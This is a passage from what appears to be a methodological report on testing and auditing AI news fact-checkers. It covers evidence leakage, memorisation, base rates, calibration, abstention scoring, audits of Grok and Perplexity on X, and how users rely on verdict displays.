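Date limits also let some later evidence through. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) cites research showing that search engines return some pages published after the cutoff even with a date filter, and finds that 4.1% of the evidence in QuanTemp++ was newer than the claim being checked.

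They also measured how much evidence published after a claim helps a model check it. They removed fact-checking sites, recovered publication dates where they could, and gave a small open model, Qwen3-14B, up to five passages for each of 2,513 AVeriTeC claims. It was right 78.2% of the time with evidence from before the claim and 84.4% with evidence from any date. Part of that gap arose because they could find no dated evidence from before the claim in 54% of cases, so the model had to answer those without any evidence in the first test. Where earlier evidence existed, the gap was 3.1 points. On QuanTemp++, which has little later evidence, there was almost no gap. Copying a finished verdict probably helps much more, judging by how well GPT-4o did when DeVerna and colleagues gave it PolitiFact's verdicts.

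A released tool should still use fact-checks, so a developer should test it twice, once with unrestricted search and once with fact-checks and pages published after the claim removed from the results. The first score estimates accuracy on claims that someone has already checked, and the second is closer to the accuracy users will get when a story first appears.

### Items the model already knows

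A language model's training data may also include how a story turned out. One test is to compare the model's accuracy on claims from before and after that data ends, but the results conflict. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% on older items to 48.7% on newer ones. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was higher on newer claims, at 80.5% compared with 72.6% on older ones. *CAAFC*, which gives Llama 3.3 outside evidence, was correct on 90.8% of 196 claims published after that model's release, nearly the same as for older claims.

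These comparisons use different claims for each period, so one set may be harder than the other. A new claim can also concern an old event. He and colleagues therefore tested for memory directly by asking six models to write a fact-check of each claim without searching, then comparing the evidence in it with the evidence in the human fact-check. For 17% to 29% of the late-2025 claims, depending on the model, the evidence matched closely enough for the claim to count as potentially known, even though its date suggested it was new. Including such claims raised F1 by as much as 11.3 points. On the claims that did not count as potentially known for any of the six models, every model's F1 was below 0.56.

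Models without search do little better than guessing on facts newer than their training data. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested them on claims based on later changes to web pages, and they judged 46% to 58% of the claims correctly.

Overall accuracy can hide how much a model relies on memory. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B claims without any evidence, then repeated the test with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. For "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", the model's probability of "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Across 2,554 claims, the share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%, but the share of false claims it rejected rose from 85% to 94%, so accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. Hiding a name also makes a claim harder to judge, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, whose training data ended before nearly all the events. GPT-2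 XL had no similar drop on true claims, which suggests that Qwen had mostly relied on memory of the outcomes.

The best protection against testing the tool on stories it already knows is to collect test items in the last weeks before release and to run the tool once with its search switched off. Items it gets right without searching are weak evidence of how well it will check future news.

### How the base rate changes precision

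The base rate is the share of false items among the items a tool checks. Suppose a tool is right about 85% of false items and 85% of true ones, and it checks 2,000 items.

| Base rate | False items flagged | True items flagged | Precision | Unflagged items that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 850 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 85% | 15% |
| 20% | 340 of 400 | 240 of 1,600 | 59% | 4% |
| 5% | 85 of 100 | 285 of 1,900 | 23% | 1% |

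The tool is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 5%, though, true items are so numerous that 15% of them outnumber all the false items it catches. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of false items flagged and *f* the share of true items flagged,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 5% of items are false and the tool catches 85% of them, it can flag only about 0.8% of true items and still reach a precision of 85%.

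Verma's classifier shows the effect in real data. Its precision was 99% on a test set in which 46% of the articles were fake, but 70% on news about new subjects, of which 12% was fake. The share of real articles it wrongly flagged, calculated from the published figures, also rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%. That rise alone would have lowered precision only to about 94%, and the lower base rate alone would have lowered it to about 96%. Together they lowered it to 70%, meaning three in ten flagged articles were real.

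A tool that scores every page a reader opens will mostly score accurate news, so its base rate of inaccurate stories will be low. An on-request tool should have a higher base rate, because people tend to ask about stories they doubt. A smaller share of its flags may therefore be false alarms than with an automatic tool that has the same error rates.

The true stories that people doubt are often strange or sensational, and a tool may do worse on these. If it were right about only 70% of them, its precision at a 50% base rate would be 74%, not 85%. A higher base rate also means that more of the items the tool passes are false. The last column of the table shows that 15% of them are false at a base rate of 50%, compared with 1% at a base rate of 5%. Developers can estimate the base rate only by labelling a sample of real requests. The share of queried posts that chatbots on X judge true is only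 a rough substitute, because those verdicts contain errors.

### Checking the confidence score

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a tool is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, a developer groups the test verdicts by confidence and calculates the accuracy of each group.

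| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 56 | 56% | 1 point |
| 75% | 200 | 136 | 68% | 7 points |
| 95% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 15 points |

Weighting each gap by the number of verdicts gives an average of (100 × 1 + 200 × 7 + 300 × 15) / 600, or 10 points. This average is called the expected calibration error. The tool is most overconfident in the verdicts users are most likely to believe. The developer could make it display 80% whenever it calculates 95%, if the correction comes from the validation set and still works on the test set.

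A confidence score can be well calibrated without being useful. This tool judges 72% of the items correctly overall, so attaching "72%" to every verdict would make it perfectly calibrated, but users could not tell which verdicts were more likely to be correct.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, a "false" verdict is right 85% of the time when half the items are false, but only 23% of the time when one in twenty is. Developers should therefore check calibration on a realistic mix of items, and check it separately for "true" and "false" verdicts. Sallami and Aïmeur don't report whether Aletheia's confidence score is calibrated, so users can't know how often a verdict with a confidence of 85 is right.

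### Scoring "unsure" answers

Suppose two tools check the same 200 items, each of which is clearly true or false. Tool A always gives a verdict and gets 160 right. Tool B gives 120 verdicts, gets 108 right, and answers "unsure" on the other 80 items. If the developer leaves out the unsure answers, B's accuracy is 90% and A's is 80%. If the developer counts them as errors, B's accuracy drops to 54% and A's stays at 80%. A tool can raise its score under the first method by answering "unsure" on every hard item, and under the second by guessing when it would otherwise answer "unsure".

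A fairer method is to report both coverage (60% for B) and selective accuracy (90%), and then to set a penalty for wrong verdicts. A correct verdict scores one point, "unsure" scores none, and a wrong verdict loses *c* points. With *c* = 1, A scores 120 and B scores 96. With *c* = 3, A scores 40 and B scores 72. B scores higher than A when *c* is above about 1.9. Under this rule, a tool should answer only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 75% when *c* is 3. The developer should choose *c* before the test, because it is easy to pick a value afterwards that favours their own tool.

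"Unsure" should score as correct for items that the labellers marked "not enough information". PolitiFact has no such grade, so DeVerna and colleagues averaged F1 over its six grades only and reported their models' abstentions separately. Aletheia's published test treats the task as a choice between real and fake, with no explanation of how "not enough information" is counted. Abstentions, like errors, should be broken down by true and false stories. A tool that answers "unsure" for half of all true stories and hardly any false ones will look accurate but leave many users doubting good journalism.

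### Repeating the same request

A developer can't tell from a single run whether a tool gives different users different answers. The developer should submit a few hundred items five times each and report the share whose verdict changed. Five repetitions are too few to establish that the verdict on any particular item is stable. If a tool says "false" nine times out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five requests will all get the same answer. Over hundreds of items, however, five repetitions each are enough to detect the instability.

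Rerunning the language model on saved copies of the retrieved pages shows how much its verdicts vary when the evidence is identical. Repeating the full request, on the same day and a week later, adds the effect of changing search results. Some of the later changes may be improvements, so the developer should check whether a new verdict is right before counting it as a fault. The test should also include the same story as a link, a headline and a paraphrase, because users will submit all three. The reported accuracy should be the average over all runs, not the result of the best run.

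### Comparing languages and political leanings

A checker can score well overall and still work badly for some users. For each language or political leaning, the developer should calculate the share of true items wrongly flagged and the share of false items missed. Comparing groups by accuracy alone is misleading if one group contains more false items than another.

The fairest way to compare a tool's accuracy across languages is to test it on the same claims, carefully translated. But translated claims about American politics don't test whether the tool can find local sources, so the test also needs claims originally written in each language. Aletheia's design can handle other languages, but it was tested only in English.

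Verhoeven and colleagues provide a good example of how to compare accuracy across political leanings. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to estimate how often their classifier was right about a typical outlet of each leaning.

| Outlet's rating | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86.2% | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| Questionable | 46.1% | 46.1% | 30.9% |

The classifier wrongly flagged 21% of articles from reliable right-leaning outlets, about three times the rate for the centre. It also caught fewer of the questionable right-leaning articles, so its main problem was that it was worse at telling reliable right-leaning outlets from questionable ones. If it had simply flagged right-leaning articles more readily, it would have caught more of the questionable ones. Lowering the threshold for right-leaning articles would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

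A political leaning that is missing from the training data is harder still for a classifier. When the classifier was trained only on left and centre outlets and tested on right-leaning ones, its Matthews coefficient fell from 0.56 to 0.19. In the opposite direction, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) also found that a smaller model had more trouble with new political orientations than with new sources. Training data should therefore include reliable and unreliable outlets of every leaning that users read.

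Developers of tools that search should compare the cited sources as well as the verdicts. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by search-enabled models leaned strongly liberal. This may affect which claims a tool can find evidence for, though it doesn't make the verdicts wrong.

All these comparisons need more items than a single overall score does. If a tool wrongly flags 15 of 100 true items in French, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 23%. A developer with 100 true items per language could easily mistake chance for bias, or miss a real difference between two languages.

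## Auditing tools the public already uses

Anyone can audit a public credibility checker by submitting news items and recording what comes back. An outside auditor usually can't see the tool's code or search settings, and the developer can change either without notice. But an audit measures the service users get, including unanswered requests, using test items the developer didn't choose.

### Many tools, few tests

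In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the RAND Corporation compiled a database of web tools for fighting disinformation. They searched the web, read reviews of the field and talked to experts, then kept the tools that nonprofit and civil society groups had made for the US market. *Fighting Disinformation Online* (Kavanagh, Cherney and colleagues, 2020) sorts these into seven types: bot detectors, codes and standards, credibility scorers, disinformation trackers, training, verification tools and whitelists. The database profiles 82 tools, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *RAND collection of Tools That Fight Disinformation Online* (2022).

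RAND's database, *Fighting Disinformation Online*, has 12 entries under credibility, and they assess different things. FakerFact sorts articles into categories such as journalism, opinion, satire and agenda-driven writing, but does not rate them true or false. The Factual gives an article 0 to 100 points for its sourcing, its author's expertise, its language and its site's reputation. Trusted Times labels articles "fake", "unreliable", "verified" or "mainstream media", which mixes judgements of the content with a description of the publisher. None of the 12 descriptions includes an accuracy figure. Kavanagh and colleagues recommended evaluating the tools rigorously, with randomised trials and long-term studies where possible.

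Several of these tools fell out of use within a few years. In 2021 *PROVENANCE* listed B.S. Detector, Fake News Detector, Trusted News and others as apparently no longer maintained, although users could still install some of them. An abandoned tool that relies on a list of fake news sites will keep giving verdicts even though nobody updates the list. Fake News Guard's makers said their extension combined linguistic and network analysis, but by 2021 outsiders could no longer verify this.

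*The Proactive Gap* (2025) reviews a newer group of tools, browser extensions that use a language model to process a web page or the user's input. Kronhardt, Lehnert and colleagues searched the Chrome and Firefox extension stores between May and July 2025, screened 951 records and included 34 extensions. The extensions did not have to be news checkers to qualify. The great majority run only when the user starts them, and few display anything inside the page. Kronhardt and colleagues consider this a weakness and want future extensions to act without being asked. Their review classifies how the extensions work but does not measure how often the answers are right.

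Sallami and Aïmeur wrote in 2026 that no existing browser extension used a language model to detect fake news. CredBot is a counterexample, but such extensions are probably rare. A reader who wants a quick check is therefore likely to ask a general assistant, which its developer may never have tested for this purpose.

### The Reporters' Lab audit of 2018

In one of the few independent audits of credibility plug-ins, the Reporters' Lab at Duke University ran 219 stories from 73 media organisations through two Chrome extensions, NewsCracker and FactoidL (McCarthy, 2018, *Fact-checking browser extensions hold promise but need further development*). The stories included hard news, long features, sports and entertainment.

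Three 18-year-old college students founded NewsCracker, which rated each page from 1 to 10 for headline strength, neutrality and accuracy, then averaged the three ratings.

| Overall score | NewsCracker's verdict | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8.0 | Trusts the article | 145 |
| 6.0 to 8.0 | Urges caution | 65 |
| Below 6.0 | Does not trust the article | 7 |
| None | Found no news to score | 2 |

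Some of the results were sensible. The Washington Post had the highest average, 9.4, and InfoWars was among the three lowest. But the Durham Herald-Sun, the Boston Globe and Duke's student newspaper all had lower averages than YourNewsWire, a known producer of fake news.

The likely cause was that NewsCracker checked an article's five most important claims by looking for them in other coverage. Other outlets often don't repeat local news, so an accurate local story could fail this test. Original reporting had the same problem. A BuzzFeed News story that named several sources got 5.6 for accuracy because "many claims could not be verified", and the Washington Post later picked the story up. The method would have favored the *Courier*'s false claim about four schools, because other sites had copied it.

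Averaging could also hide a low accuracy score. An article that scored 5.6 for accuracy and 9.2 for both its headline and its neutrality would still score 8.0 overall. A user who saw only the overall score would not know that NewsCracker had failed to confirm many of the article's claims.

FactoidL had a simpler method and much worse results. It identified what it classed as factual statements, removed the unimportant words, and searched Wikipedia for the rest. A page's accuracy score was the share of these statements with a match. The average story contained about 60 of these "factoids" and scored about 0.9%, equivalent to roughly half a match in a story of that length. FactoidL scored 154 of the 219 stories at 0% and none above 10%.

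FactoidL counted every missing match against the article, although news consists largely of things that are not in an encyclopedia yet. Aletheia avoids this mistake by labelling pages without a match "unrelated". FactoidL also often mistook opinions for factual statements, and it tended to count headlines, bylines and datelines. It found 2,645 factoids in a single YourNewsWire story. Its developer had warned users that it was "currently very hit-or-miss".

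McCarthy's method is still a good model for a small audit. McCarthy tested the finished extensions on real pages, included local and student newspapers as well as famous ones, and recorded the two pages that NewsCracker could not score. The main limitation is that McCarthy does not report a separate judgement of each story's accuracy. Without one, the audit can't show how many of NewsCracker's 145 trusted stories deserved trust, though it can show that FactoidL's scores were absurd, since hardly any articles from reputable outlets are less than 10% accurate. The outlet averages are also shaky because the sample of 219 stories from 73 outlets has an average of only three stories per outlet.

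No comparable independent audit of credibility plug-ins seems to have appeared since. Zhang and colleagues tested CredBot, but it was their own tool, and the browser audit by Xia and colleagues examined summaries. Outside testers have mostly tested chatbots instead.

### Three ways to audit a chatbot

One approach is to ask chatbots about claims known to be false. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on 10 false claims about topics in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. A chatbot that answered "false" to every question would get a perfect result, so an audit needs true claims as well.

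Another approach is to check the sources that chatbots cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims across five misinformation-prone topics. It rated the credibility of the cited sites and checked whether they supported the assistants' answers. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics. OpenAI has since replaced both of its models, but the method is still useful. An audit of verdicts alone would miss a chatbot that gives the right verdict but cites a hoax site for it, or cites a good newspaper that never reported the supposed fact.

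The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims before and after publishing its fact-checks. The second time it asked about a set of AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model answered correctly and drew on Full Fact's articles. Two other Gemini models were still wrong, which is harder to excuse once the correct answer has been published.

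### What people ask on X

The auditors chose the questions in all these tests. The largest public record of users' own questions comes from X, where anyone can tag the chatbot Grok or a similar Perplexity bot in a reply and get a public answer. Most of these requests are about posts, not articles, so they resemble pasting a claim into Veracity more than clicking a browser button on a news page.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests in the first version of the paper, from February 2026. In the latest version, from September 2026, they count 1,555,275, as Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?*. The most common message to Grok was "@grok is this true?", according to the news site Indicator.

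Three studies have estimated how many of the messages to these bots are fact-check requests. Two of them, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) and *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues), used a language model to sort Grok's exchanges by purpose.

| Study | Period in 2025 | Material | Share that asks for a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues, first version | February to September | Interactions with Grok and Perplexity | 7.6% |
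| Bobek and colleagues | March to May | 169,137 exchanges with Grok | 17.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | August to November | 41,735 exchanges with Grok | 21.7% |

The estimates probably differ because the researchers defined a fact-checking request differently. Even by the lowest estimate, fact-checking is a regular use of the bots, though it is not the main use by any of them. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 36.6% of messages asked for general information, such as the title of a film, 12.5% sought a debate and 9.9% were jokes. Politics was the most common topic, at 38.0%, just ahead of entertainment at 35.5%, and an exchange could have several topics. Most messages were not in English, so a study of only English requests misses much of the use.

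About 80% of the messages were replies in existing threads. Mei and colleagues found that fact-checking was more common deep in a conversation than at its start, and that Grok often settled disputes between users or gave one side arguments. Some people who ask whether a post is true therefore want arguments for their side, and would ignore an answer that went against them.

Other requests are not sincere questions. Wack and Warren had a language model judge the sincerity of each request in their data, and it classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous. An auditor who samples real requests has to decide whether to keep a sarcastic "is this true?" posted under an obvious joke. The tool will have to answer such requests, but the auditor will learn little from the answers about how it handles news.

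Most people who ask for checks do so only occasionally. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users called on Grok only once in their sample. The sample covered less than three months and only a fraction of all exchanges, so the real share of one-time users must be lower. Even so, developers can't count on users to learn a checker's weaknesses through practice.

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. The researchers point out that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have shown the same pattern. This agreement makes it less likely that the bots' own bias explains the result, although all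 three could share a bias.

Grok also leaves many requests unanswered. Mei and colleagues found that it replied to about 62% of the posts that called on it, during a period when X limited use more strictly for people without a paid account. Bobek and colleagues sampled Grok's replies, so their data contain no unanswered requests. An auditor should start from the requests, because a tool that answers 62% of requests and is right in 90% of its answers gives a correct answer to only about 56% of requests.

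Grok's answers are public, but few people see them. Half of the replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. Most of Grok's verdicts therefore reach only the person who asked and a few others in the thread, much like those of a private app.

### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues checked the answers against the ratings of professional fact-checkers. They also measured how often the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The results changed considerably between versions of the study.

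| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 188 |
| Grok agrees with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agree with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

In the first version, Perplexity agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7% of the time, and both bots agreed with them significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In the latest version, which used three hired fact-checkers, Grok agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with each other.

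Part of this change could be chance. For a percentage *p* measured on *n* posts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.545 and *n* at 100, this gives a margin of 9.8 points either way, so the first result is compatible with a true figure from about 45% to 64%. With 188 posts the margin is still 7 points. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats each post as a single yes-or-no result, but several fact-checkers rated each one. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers can be estimated more precisely than either percentage, since both come from the same posts and a hard post lowers both. This is how the first version could find a significant difference with so few posts. Still, a different hundred posts could easily have moved Grok's 54.5% accuracy figure by several points.

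The 57.9% measures how often Grok agreed with the fact-checkers, so the other 42.1% should not be read as its error rate. When the fact-checkers disagree about a post, no answer can match all of them. If the three fact-checkers never gave three different verdicts on the same post, an average agreement of 59.3% between pairs would mean that they were unanimous on about 39% of the posts and split two to one on the other 61%. A tool that always sided with the majority would then agree with a fact-checker 100% of the time on the unanimous posts and two thirds of the time on the rest, or about 80% overall, which is the highest possible score. If some posts did get three different verdicts, the maximum would be lower.

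The 57.9% reveals little, because under the same assumption Grok could reach it in two very different ways. It could match every unanimous verdict while usually agreeing with the minority on the split posts, or it could always agree with the majority on the split posts while matching only 44% of the unanimous verdicts. The first tool would be excellent on clear cases, but the second would be dangerous because it would get most of them wrong. An audit should report the unanimous posts separately and count disagreement with those verdicts as error. On the split posts, the auditor can check whether the tool flagged the dispute to the user.

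Much of the disagreement probably involves intermediate verdicts. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one said "true" while the other said "false". On the remaining 33.8% they differed by less, as when one called a post false and the other called it partly true. Wack and Warren found much closer agreement when they asked a Perplexity model about posts on which Grok had given a definite verdict. Among the posts it could resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Their sample also left out insincere requests, and they used a different version of Perplexity, so the two results are not directly comparable.

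The first version of the study also tested versions of Grok through its programming interface. These agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Testing a model through its programming interface can therefore overestimate how well the public tool built on it performs. The tool may use a different prompt, search less or run an older model, and users can't see which.

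Audits also go out of date. Renault and colleagues' latest figures are for Grok-3, but X was already running Grok-4 by the time Mei and colleagues collected their data in August 2025.

### How many of the doubted posts are true

Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10% of the replies from January and February 2026 that asked Grok to check something with phrases such as "is this true". Removing deleted posts and questions about replies left 29,294 posts. They used a language model to classify Grok's answers and compared its classifications with those of two people on 100 answers.

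| Grok's verdict | Share of the 24,439 posts with an answer |
|---|---|
| True | 40.0% |
| False | 37.9% |
| Mixed | 20.0% |
| Declined to judge | 2.1% |

Among posts with a definite verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. The share was 53.2% when Wack and Warren counted only sincere requests, and between 49% and 58% in every subject they looked at, from religion to climate.

These are Grok's judgements, and its mistakes could greatly distort the estimated share of true posts. If Grok wrongly rejects 20% of true posts and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones, the errors nearly cancel out and the real share is 52%. If it wrongly rejects 10% of true posts and accepts 30% of false ones, the real share is only 36%. Wack and Warren checked for this by using Perplexity's judgements on 600 requests as the reference, which gave a share of 50.2%. That is reassuring, though two language models with access to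 similar web pages may make similar mistakes.

If even roughly half of the posts users doubt are true, lists of fact-checked claims poorly represent what users ask about. Wack and Warren analysed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations and found that only 8% were "true". The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and rated 73.7% of claims true. An auditor who takes claims from the usual archives will learn very little about how often a tool rejects true claims, and the high base rate of false claims will make the tool's precision look too good.

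The study covers two months on a single platform. People who tag a bot in public under a viral post may doubt different things from people who click a button beside a newspaper article. Only 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% were about whether someone had really said something. Nearly all the rest concerned factual claims, which a news checker also has to assess.

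Grok's answers were hard for users to verify. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. A reader who is told "reports confirm this" has no source to check, and an auditor cannot tell whether Grok misread a good report or found nothing. Auditors should count answers without a usable source as a separate fault, even when the verdict is right.

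### One fake video, 312 answers

Averages over thousands of posts don't show what happens when many people ask about the same post. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, collected about 130,000 of Grok's posts related to the conflict. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examines several cases.

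The clearest example is an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which its uploader presented as real footage from Tel Aviv. It had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok answered 312 times. Its answers contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Some called the video fabricated. Others called the damage real and attributed it to an actual missile attack on the airport in May, or placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok's answers also cited the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" as text in the video, but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

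At first, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. At that rate, if two people asked separately, there was about a 43% chance that only one of them would be told this. Then a Community Note appeared under the post. Community Notes are corrections that X users write and rate, and X displays a note if enough raters find it helpful. Grok began citing the note within about a minute, and cited it 67 times to say that the video was not authentic. A few answers still described the footage as real.

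More than two thirds of the early answers did not confirm the uploader's story, so an auditor who had asked only once would most likely have recorded a success. DFRLab didn't need to repeat the question itself because hundreds of users had already asked it in public.

Another fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok judged it to be real several times, citing accurate reports from CNN, CBS News and Newsweek. Those reports described actual strikes on Israel but contained no evidence about this video. A tool that checks articles can make the same mistake by treating good coverage of an event as proof of one doubtful detail. In the *Courier*'s case, genuine reports about lead in Marlow Bay's water would not show that the problem affected four schools.

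Grok also gave inconsistent answers about who ran an account. It told one user that Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military, and told another that it was not. On other questions its answers were consistent. A post seen more than four million times claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In the more than 170 answers about the post that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently replied that it could not verify the claim.

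DFRLab picked these cases because they had gone viral, so they don't provide an error rate for ordinary requests. Newer versions of Grok still have the problem. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) covers the war that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. It describes fakes that Grok missed and correct answers in which Grok cited fact-checkers.

Grok can also make errors when it uses Community Notes. In October 2025, it gave users a date of 2017 for a video used by the broadcaster MSNBC, but the footage was new. According to *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, Grok had relied on a proposed note that other users had not approved, and it gave the correct date two days later.

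Grok usually has no approved note to rely on. Wack and Warren found that only 968 of their 29,294 posts ever displayed one, and only 55 did so before a user first asked Grok about the post. Grok typically answered in about a minute, while the median note appeared more than seven hours after the first request. An audit that begins the next day will therefore test an easier task, because some notes will have appeared by then.

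## Presenting the verdict so that users can catch its errors

Every checker makes mistakes, so its display should help users notice them. A more basic problem with many displays is that users misunderstand what the verdict means.

### What users make of a bare score

In *User Experience Design for Automatic Credibility Assessment of News Content About COVID-19*, Schulz, Rauenbusch and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of a screen that showed a credibility score. An algorithm calculated the score from 25 features of an article's language, such as spelling, sentiment and vocabulary variety. In July 2021 the researchers watched six people in Germany, aged 16 to 69, click through the first version. It showed each article's "trustworthiness" on a grey scale, next to a verification icon and sub-scores for qualities such as emotionality.

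Most of the six did not understand the scale. One wondered whether a 7 for emotionality meant seven emotional passages. They kept asking who had made the judgement, and one assumed that the platform's staff checked the articles by hand. The design also led some of them to believe that someone had thoroughly fact-checked the article, when the algorithm had analysed only its language.

In October 2021 the researchers surveyed 50 people about a new version, which showed a percentage, a large label reading "credible" and the names of the organisations behind the score. Respondents first read a short article with no source or author and rated its credibility, giving a median of 49%. The researchers then showed them a made-up score of 83% for the same article and asked what it meant. Of the respondents, 43% said it meant credible or very credible, 40% said partly credible and 17% said not credible.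 More than half therefore interpreted the score differently from the label beside it.

Schulz and colleagues think the scale had become clearer, since it prompted few questions. But respondents had just used the same scale for their own ratings, and they had no moderator to ask. Most said the score had not changed their opinion of the article, though this is only self-reported. Respondents complained much more about the article's missing source than about not knowing who had produced the score.

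Longer help texts probably won't solve the problem, because users often ask for more information and then ignore it. A short line such as "This score rates the writing, and nobody has checked the facts" could prevent the most serious misunderstanding.

### Counting two kinds of error

People can fully understand a display and still accept a wrong verdict. To test whether a display helps users catch errors, researchers show people right and wrong verdicts in known proportions and record what they decide about each item. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong verdicts that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of right verdicts that they reject. A comparison group judges the same items without the tool.

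In a hypothetical test, users judge whether 100 news claims are true. The checker's verdict is right on 70 and wrong on 30.

| | No tool | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users correct where the verdict is right | 50 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 53 of 70 |
| Users correct where the verdict is wrong | 18 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| **Users correct overall** | **68%** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Under-reliance | | 7% | 24% |
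| Over-reliance | | 50% | 10% |

Both displays raise accuracy from 68% to 80%. With display A, users accept nearly every correct verdict but also half of the wrong ones. With display B, they catch 27 of the 30 errors but reject 17 correct verdicts.

The comparison group matters because people misjudge some claims with or without a tool. Users of display A misjudged 15 of the claims on which the tool's verdict was wrong, but people with no tool misjudged 12 of them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when wrong verdicts make people less accurate than they would be without help.

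Which display is better depends on how often the checker is right. If *q* is the checker's accuracy, *u* is under-reliance and *o* is over-reliance,

users' accuracy = *q*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *o*)

If the checker is right 90% of the time, users are right 89% of the time with display A and 77% with display B. If it is right only 50% of the time, users are right 71% of the time with display A and 83% with display B. These figures assume that users behave the same way with a good checker as with a bad one, which may not be true once they have some experience with the checker.

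Wrong verdicts in such a test have to look like right ones, or people will spot them by their style. The test also needs more errors than a good checker would make, since a tool that is right 95% of the time gives only five wrong verdicts per 100. But people who meet an error every few minutes may become more suspicious than ordinary users, so these tests may underestimate over-reliance. The tests also measure how people judge a claim, not whether they then believe or share it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested belief and sharing with political headlines.

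### Explanations compared with the evidence itself

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The researchers divided 80 crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection written to fool readers.

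People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw ten passages from Wikipedia and 74% for those who saw GPT-3.5's explanation. Participants took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. The results were very different when the explanation was wrong, so these averages are not enough to choose the explanation over the passages.

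| What people saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. On the other 22%, people who read the explanations did worse than people who saw only the claim. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and often said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. People who resisted a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

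Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but made people less accurate when the ordinary explanation would have been right. GPT-3.5 could argue convincingly for a false claim. For the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, one argument repeated the false ranking and the other correctly ranked him fifth. Showing the passages with the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and was not significantly better than showing the passages alone.

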